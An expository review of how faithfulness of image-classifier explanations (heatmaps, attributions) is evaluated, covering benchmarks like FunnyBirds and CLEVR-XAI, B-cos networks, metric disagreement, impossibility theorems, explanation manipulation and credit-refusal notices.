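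Some methods fail even the simple yes-or-no check. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) examined methods that build a heatmap from the main pattern in a layer's feature maps, without using any class score. These heatmaps barely changed when the team scrambled the final part of the network, which turns features into an answer. They can show where something interesting is in the photograph, but not why the classifier answered "cardinal" instead of "house finch". Ra-NEM passes the check, with a correlation of only 0.051 between its heatmaps for the original and scrambled networks. This shows that its heatmaps depend on the weights, but a random pattern computed from those weights would also pass.

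## Can explanations be checked against a known right answer?

Perturbation tests and randomisation tests don't compare a heatmap with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph. A birdwatcher can identify a cardinal in the photograph and outline it, but studying the photograph won't reveal which parts led the network to its answer, because that is a fact about the network. As Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, people can annotate where an object is, but the classifier may rely on evidence outside that region.

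Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they know at least part of the right answer. Some build artificial images, some put several photographs in one frame, some plant a shortcut in the training data, and some ask doctors to outline the disease. All of these methods depend on the classifier using the evidence the researchers think it uses.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of 50 species of cartoon bird made from 3D models. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen at random from 2,592 possibilities. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied lighting and viewpoints and random objects in the background.

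This design lets a computer redraw any image without a given part, such as the beak. The classifiers had seen birds with missing parts in training, whereas painting out the beak in a real photograph would produce an out-of-distribution input. If the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species were counted as equally correct in training.

To compare different kinds of explanation, the team turns each one into an importance number for every part (for a heatmap, the sum of its values over that part) and a list of the parts that count as important. They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1.

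Completeness measures whether the list contains enough parts. The classifier's answer should stay the same when only the listed parts remain, and change when they disappear. The list should also include enough parts to identify the species. Since a list of everything would do well on these checks, half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects that hardly affect the classifier.

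Correctness measures whether the importance numbers are in the right order. The computer removes each part in turn and records how far the raw score falls. It then calculates the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between these drops and the explanation's numbers for each of the $N$ test images:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Suppose the beak matters most to the classifier, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet. A heatmap that ranks the tail above the wings but gets the rest right has a rank correlation of 0.9 and scores 0.95. Random rankings would score 0.5 on average.

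Contrastivity measures whether an explanation depends on the class being explained. The test uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, with no overlap between the pairs. The parts shared with the first species should get more importance in the explanation for that species than in the explanation for the second, and vice versa. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 here too.

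The team tested 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method, including these:

| Classifier | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
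| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| BagNet | Its own heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet, which scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, did best overall. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap suits a classifier that works patch by patch. Grad-CAM's results depend heavily on the classifier, so a single score for it would mean little.

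Nearly every method scores lowest on correctness, and the raw scores make the results look better than they are. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10. The best of all 24 results, RISE on the vision transformer, was 0.79, or a correlation of 0.58. The explanations usually found the parts that mattered but ranked them poorly.

Flaws in the "ground truth" could partly explain this. Removing one part at a time measures importance properly only if each part contributes separately. If a classifier can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing one may change the output very little, and both will look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and say that a heatmap may be too crude a summary of the network.

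LIME's mean score is about 0.3 on all three classifiers, even though its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91, because the team entered zero for the other two scores. They treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no mask, which has no importance numbers. But LIME computes a weight for every patch, so a different conversion might have given it a respectable mean.

Papers that claim to beat earlier methods now use FunnyBirds as a test. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds heatmaps from named concepts, such as "yellow beak". It uses FunnyBirds as one of its faithfulness tests and reports state-of-the-art performance. The three standard FunnyBirds scores depend on which parts an explanation picks out, so a method could score well even if it gave the concepts the wrong names.

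### Do the results carry over?

Cartoon birds are much simpler than real ones. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore them. That is mildly reassuring, but a network trained on real photographs may rely on the background. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

Another artificial dataset gives a very different ranking of methods. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) pairs computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network classifies each image and question into one of 28 answers. When a question is about a single object, the heatmap should fall on that object, and the score is the share of the heatmap's total that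 falls there.

The network correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions. For those answers, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, Guided Backpropagation 0.58, the plain gradient 0.49 and Grad-CAM 0.09. This ranking nearly reverses the results of the randomisation test, which the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues blame the randomisation test for the disagreement because it examines an altered model instead of the one in use.

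The ranking by Samek's team also has weaknesses. Samek helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, and the team chose each method's settings by its score on the same questions used for the ranking. Those settings can change a score greatly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when it started from the dataset's average colour, but 0.27 when it started from a black image. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably lowered its score, since it rose to 0.29 for large objects, though Grad-CAM still came last. On FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM with VGG16 came close to the top. The two benchmarks use different tasks, networks and scores, so neither result refutes the other, but either ranking may not hold for chest X-rays.

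CLEVR-XAI also assumes that the network gets its answer from the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this by looking separately at questions about colour, where the answer can only come from the object, and the scores of the best methods barely changed. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a network may have to compare "the tiny sphere" with its neighbours to find it, and a shadow, which the target outlines leave out, can reveal an object's shape. FunnyBirds is stronger on this point because it removes parts and measures how the classifier's score changes.

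### Several photographs in one frame

The grid pointing game uses real photographs. Suppose a cardinal, a guitar, a bus and a teapot each fill one quarter of a frame. The heatmap for "cardinal" should fall on the cardinal's quarter. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, define the score as the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

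$$\text{grid score} = \frac{P_{\text{right}}}{P_{\text{right}} + P_{\text{others}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{right}}$ is the total positive attribution on the correct photograph, and $P_{\text{others}}$ is the total on the others. A heatmap with all its positive attribution on the correct photograph scores 1, and one spread evenly over four images scores 0.25.

This score is the main numerical support for a well-known claim about interpretability by design. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, describe their networks as "highly interpretable". An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$, and the result depends on the lengths of both and on the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power $B$:

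$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos(x,w)|^{B} \, \mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the better match counts nine times as much instead of three times. The network can produce a high score only if its weights align closely with the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble useful patterns in the images.

For any image, a B-cos network reduces to a single matrix, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. Multiplying each pixel by its weight in the row for "cardinal" gives a heatmap whose values add up exactly to the cardinal score. This is an advantage over LIME, whose stand-in model only approximates the classifier. But Böhle and colleagues note that many ordinary networks also have an exact linear summary for each image, and that people find those summaries hard to read. So the claim that B-cos networks are more interpretable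 needs further evidence, which comes from how the heatmaps look and from the grid game.

*B-cos Networks* uses 500 grids of nine photographs, chosen from those the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence. In the follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), a B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2% on the grid test, compared with 11.1% for an evenly spread heatmap. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The B-cos network's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, 0.2 points below the ordinary network's.

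The B-cos network's lead nearly disappears on FunnyBirds, where its mean score is 0.82, against 0.81 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. One reason may be that the grid score ignores negative values, so scattered positive noise lowers a heatmap's score, while FunnyBirds sums all the values within each part, so some of the noise cancels out.

The grid game also relies on the assumption that only the cardinal's quarter contains evidence for "cardinal". Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two different breeds, in which the second dog did influence the score for the first dog's breed. A faithful heatmap would highlight both dogs and score lower as a result. The B-cos follow-up similarly acknowledges that small contributions from the other photographs may be faithful, and it reports better scores when only the strongest pixels are counted.

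To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues built DiFull, a modified network that passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classification head. The other photographs can't affect its score, so any attribution outside the photograph being scored is definitely wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, which catches methods that highlight anything dog-like whether or not the score depends on it. Testing on DiFull can't show which pixels inside the photograph mattered, and the network is wired differently from the one people use.

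The same experiments showed that some rankings depend on the layer at which researchers apply each method. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared.

An explanation can be faithful but hard to read. For some B-cos networks, the heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image for every class. They accurately showed what the networks had learned, which was to use the edges to raise all the scores and the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The team changed the training targets so that the networks would rely on positive evidence instead, and the heatmaps moved to the objects. Tidying up only the heatmaps would have made them look just as good but hidden what the networks were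 doing.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the classifier has learned it. They then know one thing that a good explanation should reveal. In LIME's husky experiment, people noticed the planted shortcut, which was snow in the background, but snow is easy to see and anyone can guess that it might matter.

Adebayo and colleagues considered the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. A hospital has no reason to collect tagged X-rays and look at their heatmaps unless it already suspects the tags. The team trained classifiers on images with planted signals, then tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and methods that list the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut in advance.

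The explanation methods did particularly badly when the signal was a blurred background. A heatmap can draw attention to a tag, but if it highlights the background, a viewer may not realise that the classifier is using the blur. Concept-based methods can test for blur only if the user supplies it as a concept. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a planted mark that the classifier ignored, so even a user who notices a suspicious tag can't be sure that the classifier relies on it.

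An earlier study by Adebayo's group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), tested heatmaps on classifiers with four kinds of fault, including a planted shortcut and mislabelled training examples. Researchers who knew about a planted background could see it in the heatmaps. But the 54 people in the user study generally failed to identify faulty classifiers from the heatmaps and relied mostly on the classifiers' answers.

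*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It measures how much information explanations carry about whether a classifier depends on a shortcut, and finds that they often carry a lot, in forms that people rarely notice. If that is right, software might be able to find this information, but it would still be little help to a radiologist looking at one heatmap at a time.

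### When radiologists draw the answer

For real medical images, the closest thing to a right answer is an expert's outline of the disease. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with such outlines on chest X-rays. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to measure how closely experts' outlines match. The team then measured how much the heatmaps from seven methods overlapped with the outlines, and how often each heatmap's brightest point fell inside them.

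Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Heatmaps tended to match the outlines better when the classifier was more confident.

The human comparison shows that vague outlines don't fully explain the poor scores. But even a faithful heatmap will miss the outline if the classifier relied on something else, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The results are good evidence against using heatmaps to locate disease, but much weaker evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful.

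The opposite mistake is to treat better overlap as better faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another with an extra penalty for when its Grad-CAM heatmap failed to move with the image as the image was flipped or cropped. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either network.

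| Measure | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps clearly moved towards the tumours, but the perturbation tests gave conflicting results on whether they became more faithful. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report tumour localisation and faithfulness separately.

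The experiment used only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. The insertion and deletion scores vary by about 0.07 between the five splits of the data, which is more than the differences in the table, so the results don't establish that faithfulness stayed the same. The argument still holds, because a heatmap can move towards a tumour without the classifier relying on the tumour any more than before.

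Earlier work found that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the rest of the scan, partly because of how doctors chose which slice to include. For pituitary tumours, the normally trained network was right 94.9% of the time, but the brightest point of its heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of scans. The heatmap may be wrong, or it may be fairly accurate because the network barely relies on the tumour.

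### Important to whom?

Knowing everything about how the data arose doesn't settle which features an explanation should highlight. Stefan Haufe and other brain imaging researchers explained this problem in 2014 using linear models.

Suppose a classifier has to tell a pale species of bird from a dark one, in photographs taken in different light. The brightness of the bird in the photograph, $x_1$, depends on both its plumage and the light. The brightness of the snow beside it, $x_2$, depends only on the light. If $s$ is the signal from the plumage and $d$ is the noise from the light, then

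$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best linear rule subtracts the snow's brightness from the bird's, which removes the effect of the light. The snow's weight of −1 is equal in magnitude to the bird's weight of 1, although the snow is equally bright on average for both species. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it cancels the noise in another variable.

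Let $s$ be 1 for the pale species and −1 for the dark one, both equally common, and let $d$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The snow alone predicts the species no better than chance, and the bird's brightness alone is right about 63% of the time, but the two together are always right. If $s$ is 1 and $d$ is 3, the bird contributes 4 to the score and the snow contributes −3. A heatmap of these contributions would highlight the snow almost as strongly as the bird.

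A viewer might conclude that one species prefers snow, or that the classifier is cheating, and both would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists against the same error, since a large weight on a brain region doesn't show that the region is involved in the task. Their remedy for linear models is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how the features vary together. In this example,

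$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the bird keeps its importance and the snow gets none.

One could reply that the original weights were faithful to the model, because the classifier does use the snow. Making the snow brighter changes the score, and removing it cuts accuracy from 100% to 63%. An explanation that gave the snow zero weight would hide that the classifier will perform poorly in summer.

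This reply seems right if the explanation is supposed to describe the classifier. But then "important" can't also mean "different between the two species", which is what a biologist looking at the heatmap probably wants to know. The same conflict could arise in a brain scan, where a network might classify a possible tumour by comparing it with healthy tissue on the other side, as a radiologist might. A faithful heatmap would highlight both sides, and a test based on the tumour's outline would count the healthy side as an error.

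## Why do evaluation scores disagree, and can any of them be trusted?

Metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness can also define "important" in conflicting ways. Suppose a photograph of a cardinal has three patches, A, B and C. The classifier gives "cardinal" a score of 0.85 if A or B (or both) is visible and 0.10 if neither is. It adds 0.05 if C is visible, so the full image scores 0.90. One explanation selects only A, and another selects only C.

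| Selected patch | Score with only this patch | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this patch | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency, because A alone nearly restores the full score. C is better by comprehensiveness, because removing A changes nothing while B remains. Selecting A and B together would do well on both measures, but an explanation limited to one patch can't.

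Shanklin and colleagues used a similar case with four features to prove that such measures can reverse each other's rankings. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their example, so the conflict doesn't require an oddly behaved classifier. It also doesn't require grey squares or other damage to the image.

### How consistent are the metrics?

An early study of real heatmaps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), found conflicts of this kind and others that are harder to excuse. It used techniques from psychology for checking whether a test gives consistent results. The researchers trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, then used four methods to make heatmaps for 10,000 test images. They added the output of an edge detector as a baseline.

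One of their perturbation tests replaced the 100 highest-ranked pixels in order, as in deletion. Another started from the lowest-ranked pixels, and replacing these should barely change the score if the heatmap is good. The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. In the first test, either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input did best, depending on whether the team filled the pixels with random colours or the average colour. In the second, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

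A test of faithfulness gave one of its best scores to the output of an edge detector, which had no connection to the classifier. The edge detector scored well because it ranks large plain areas lowest, and replacing part of a blue sky with another plain colour removes little information. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input were also at a disadvantage because they assign negative numbers to evidence against the class, so their lowest-ranked pixels were the most negative ones, not the ones that mattered least.

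Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, lowered the highest value to 0.37.

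A low alpha means that a method's average score over a dataset is a poor guide to the faithfulness of the one heatmap a doctor is looking at. It doesn't prove that the metric is faulty, since one method might be more faithful than another on some images and less faithful on others. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one network, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

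### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the problem is general. For LATEC, a much larger benchmark, the team compared 17 heatmap methods on ordinary images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space), using three datasets and three networks for each type of data. They computed about 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (how little a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (how few pixels carry most of the importance).

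For each method, the team tested whether the metrics for a given property ranked it more consistently than random ranks would. On images, the faithfulness metrics passed this test in 44% of cases on average, and the robustness metrics in 40%. Failing the test doesn't mean the ranks were random, because 11 ranks are too few to measure their spread precisely. Still, metrics that measured the same thing well should have passed far more often.

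How much the metrics disagreed depended heavily on the heatmap method and little on the network or dataset. The faithfulness metrics agreed in every case about Expected Gradients and in none about occlusion, which hides one region at a time. Guided Backpropagation ranked first of the 17 methods on two faithfulness metrics and last on ROAD.

Klein and colleagues propose a ranking scheme that makes such selective reporting harder:

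1. For each metric, take a method's median score on every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods on that metric.
3. Report each method's mean and median rank across the metrics for a property.
4. Report the standard deviation of those ranks as well, so that readers can see how far the metrics disagreed.

Using ranks avoids adding up scores with different units, some of which have no upper limit. But a method's average rank still depends on which metrics are included. Several of LATEC's faithfulness metrics are variants of deletion, so a method's performance on deletion counts several times in its average.

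Expected Gradients did unexpectedly well in the benchmark. None of the 18 earlier studies in the team's comparison had tested it. It works like Integrated Gradients, but averages over many starting images from the data instead of using one, such as a black image. On images, it had the best mean rank for robustness, 4.2, and the second best for faithfulness, 5.9, behind a version of SHAP at 4.8. It also did well on 3D volumes, but on point clouds it ranked in the middle of the 14 methods for both properties, although Klein and colleagues say that it consistently ranks among the top methods.

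Expected Gradients also came last of the 17 on all three complexity metrics for images. Klein and colleagues doubt those metrics, which treat every pixel separately and so rate a compact Grad-CAM blob as more complex than a scatter of single dots. Yet the three metrics agreed almost perfectly, so agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right.

LIME had the worst mean rank for faithfulness on images and the best on point clouds, so a ranking from one kind of data may not apply to another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that explanation scores depended mainly on the dataset, though it didn't test deep networks. LATEC also compares methods only with one another, so its top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

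### When the explanations disagree

People who use explanations often face a more immediate form of disagreement, in which two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME's weights and SHAP's values mean different things.

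The team turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one explanation lists crest, bill and tail, and another lists crest, tail and snow, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

For a network that sorted news stories by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP, applied to whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The pixel figure probably exaggerates the disagreement a viewer would notice, because two noisy heatmaps can highlight the same bird but rank its pixels differently. The high correlation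 between LIME and SHAP isn't strong evidence that they were right, since both rely on the same kind of stand-in model.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

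- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for data in tables (23%).

Matching intuition is a test of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to settle the matter, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people. Their not turning to a metric is understandable, because LATEC's results suggest that they might then have had to settle which metric to use.

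*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the classifier's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could be convenient for users, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong.

### What SHAP values can't guarantee

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy mathematical conditions that other methods don't, but that doesn't settle which method to trust. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions can make an attribution useless for some of the questions people most want to ask.

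The theorem concerns attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the classifier's score for the input $x$ and its average score over some reference inputs $\mu$, such as a black image or the training set:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,[f(X)]$$

Linearity applies when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

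An example with one feature shows why these conditions cause trouble. Suppose a classifier's cancer score depends only on the brightness of the timestamp on an X-ray. The score is 0.2 for the reference, a black timestamp, and 0.8 for the actual timestamp, which has a brightness of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.6. At a brightness of 0.5, the score could still be rising, have levelled off, or be falling after a peak at 0.4. The attribution is 0.6 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether making the timestamp slightly brighter would raise the score, lower it or do nothing.

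Conversely, two classifiers can respond identically to any brightness near 0.5 but get different attributions, because they score a black timestamp differently. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The reference must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible classifiers must also be rich enough to contain curves like these, and ordinary neural networks satisfy this easily. Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour obeys

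$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether the score depends on the timestamp, sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects a dependence that exists, and specificity is how reliably it reports no dependence when there is none. Both refer to the worst case among all possible classifiers. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Attributions could still work well on the networks people train, despite a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. They checked how well each attribution method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every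 method was close to guessing.

The image test was harsh because it evaluated the methods on single pixels. People don't usually look at a heatmap to learn what one pixel does, and the methods might have done better on larger regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Users still have several options despite this result. All the methods give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Users can also query the classifier directly instead of relying on an attribution, by changing the timestamp many times and recording the scores. For ten features and a classifier whose score can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the dependences of a given size without any false alarms. A computer can run that many queries, though it is a large number for one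 X-ray.

Despite the theorem, the 0.6 is the correct difference between this timestamp and a black one. The error comes from treating it as the effect of a small change. Grad-CAM isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that is no reason to trust Grad-CAM more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two features carry almost the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that stays the same for all those models must be wrong for some.

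### The same answer with a different heatmap

Even a heatmap from a trusted method may be the result of tampering. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs that left the classifier's output almost unchanged but replaced the heatmap with one of their choice. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. In another example, the heatmap showed text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

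The method starts from the original image $x$ and adjusts a copy $x'$ to minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h^{t}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ is the target heatmap and $g$ is the classifier's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ balances the two. The team tested this on 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The VGG-16 classifier's prediction stayed the same every time, and the attack also worked on three other networks.

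Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the shape of the network's function. All the images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it keeps the score constant but changes the gradient's direction a lot. Standard units compute $\max(0, z)$, which has a sharp corner at zero, so the surface has many kinks. They replaced that function with a smooth curve only when computing the heatmap, which largely restored the original heatmaps. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed heatmap, but this was considerably harder.

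For the plain gradient, the altered heatmap is in a sense faithful, because it correctly gives the slope at the altered image. But a slope that changes completely after an invisible edit is of little use to a doctor. The heatmap could still get a perfect result on a metric that compared it only with tiny changes in the score.

The owner of a classifier can also tamper with the classifier itself. In an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020, the model discriminates on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still lists this vulnerability among the most significant findings in its field. Cheating may not require an attack, since a provider with several valid explanations of one decision can show the most flattering one, as *On the Definition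 and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out.

### Three choices inside every metric

Most of this work treats disagreement between metrics as a fault in the metrics, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the idea of faithfulness itself. Everyone agrees that an explanation should match what the model does, but this requirement is incomplete because an explanation such as "patch A" could mean either that A is enough for the answer or that the answer depends on A. In the opening example, A is enough but the answer doesn't depend on it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore give opposite results, and both are correct because they test different claims.

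Shanklin and colleagues write a metric as a combination of three choices:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

The first choice, $\nu$, is which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original. The second, $\ell$, is how to judge the classifier's scores $s$ on each comparison, and the third, $\mathcal{A}$, is how to combine the judgements. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, including these five:

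| Metric | Inputs to compare with the original | A good result | How to combine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected parts | The score falls a lot | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The selected parts alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked parts restored step by step | The score rises early | Average over steps |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The fall matches the attribution's prediction | Average squared error |
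| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of parts replaced | Groups with larger attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |

This explains the reversed rankings well, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. When Tomsett and colleagues filled pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the best method changed. Few users would say they wanted an explanation relative to one fill and not the other. In the breast scans that Poolpol and colleagues tested, black patches seem to have ruined the classifier's answer wherever they were placed, which would be a measurement problem. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the fill, could be treated either as part of what a user wants explained or as a measurement problem. Their framework also leaves out ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

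### Why was the loan refused?

If the missing choices depend on what an explanation is for, a specific use should help settle them. Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notices must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and under official guidance these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

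Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which reasons to give for a complex model's decision. The method groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, to divide the difference in risk score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

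A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the reference profile should probably be someone who only just qualified. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, with every input at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction.

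The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

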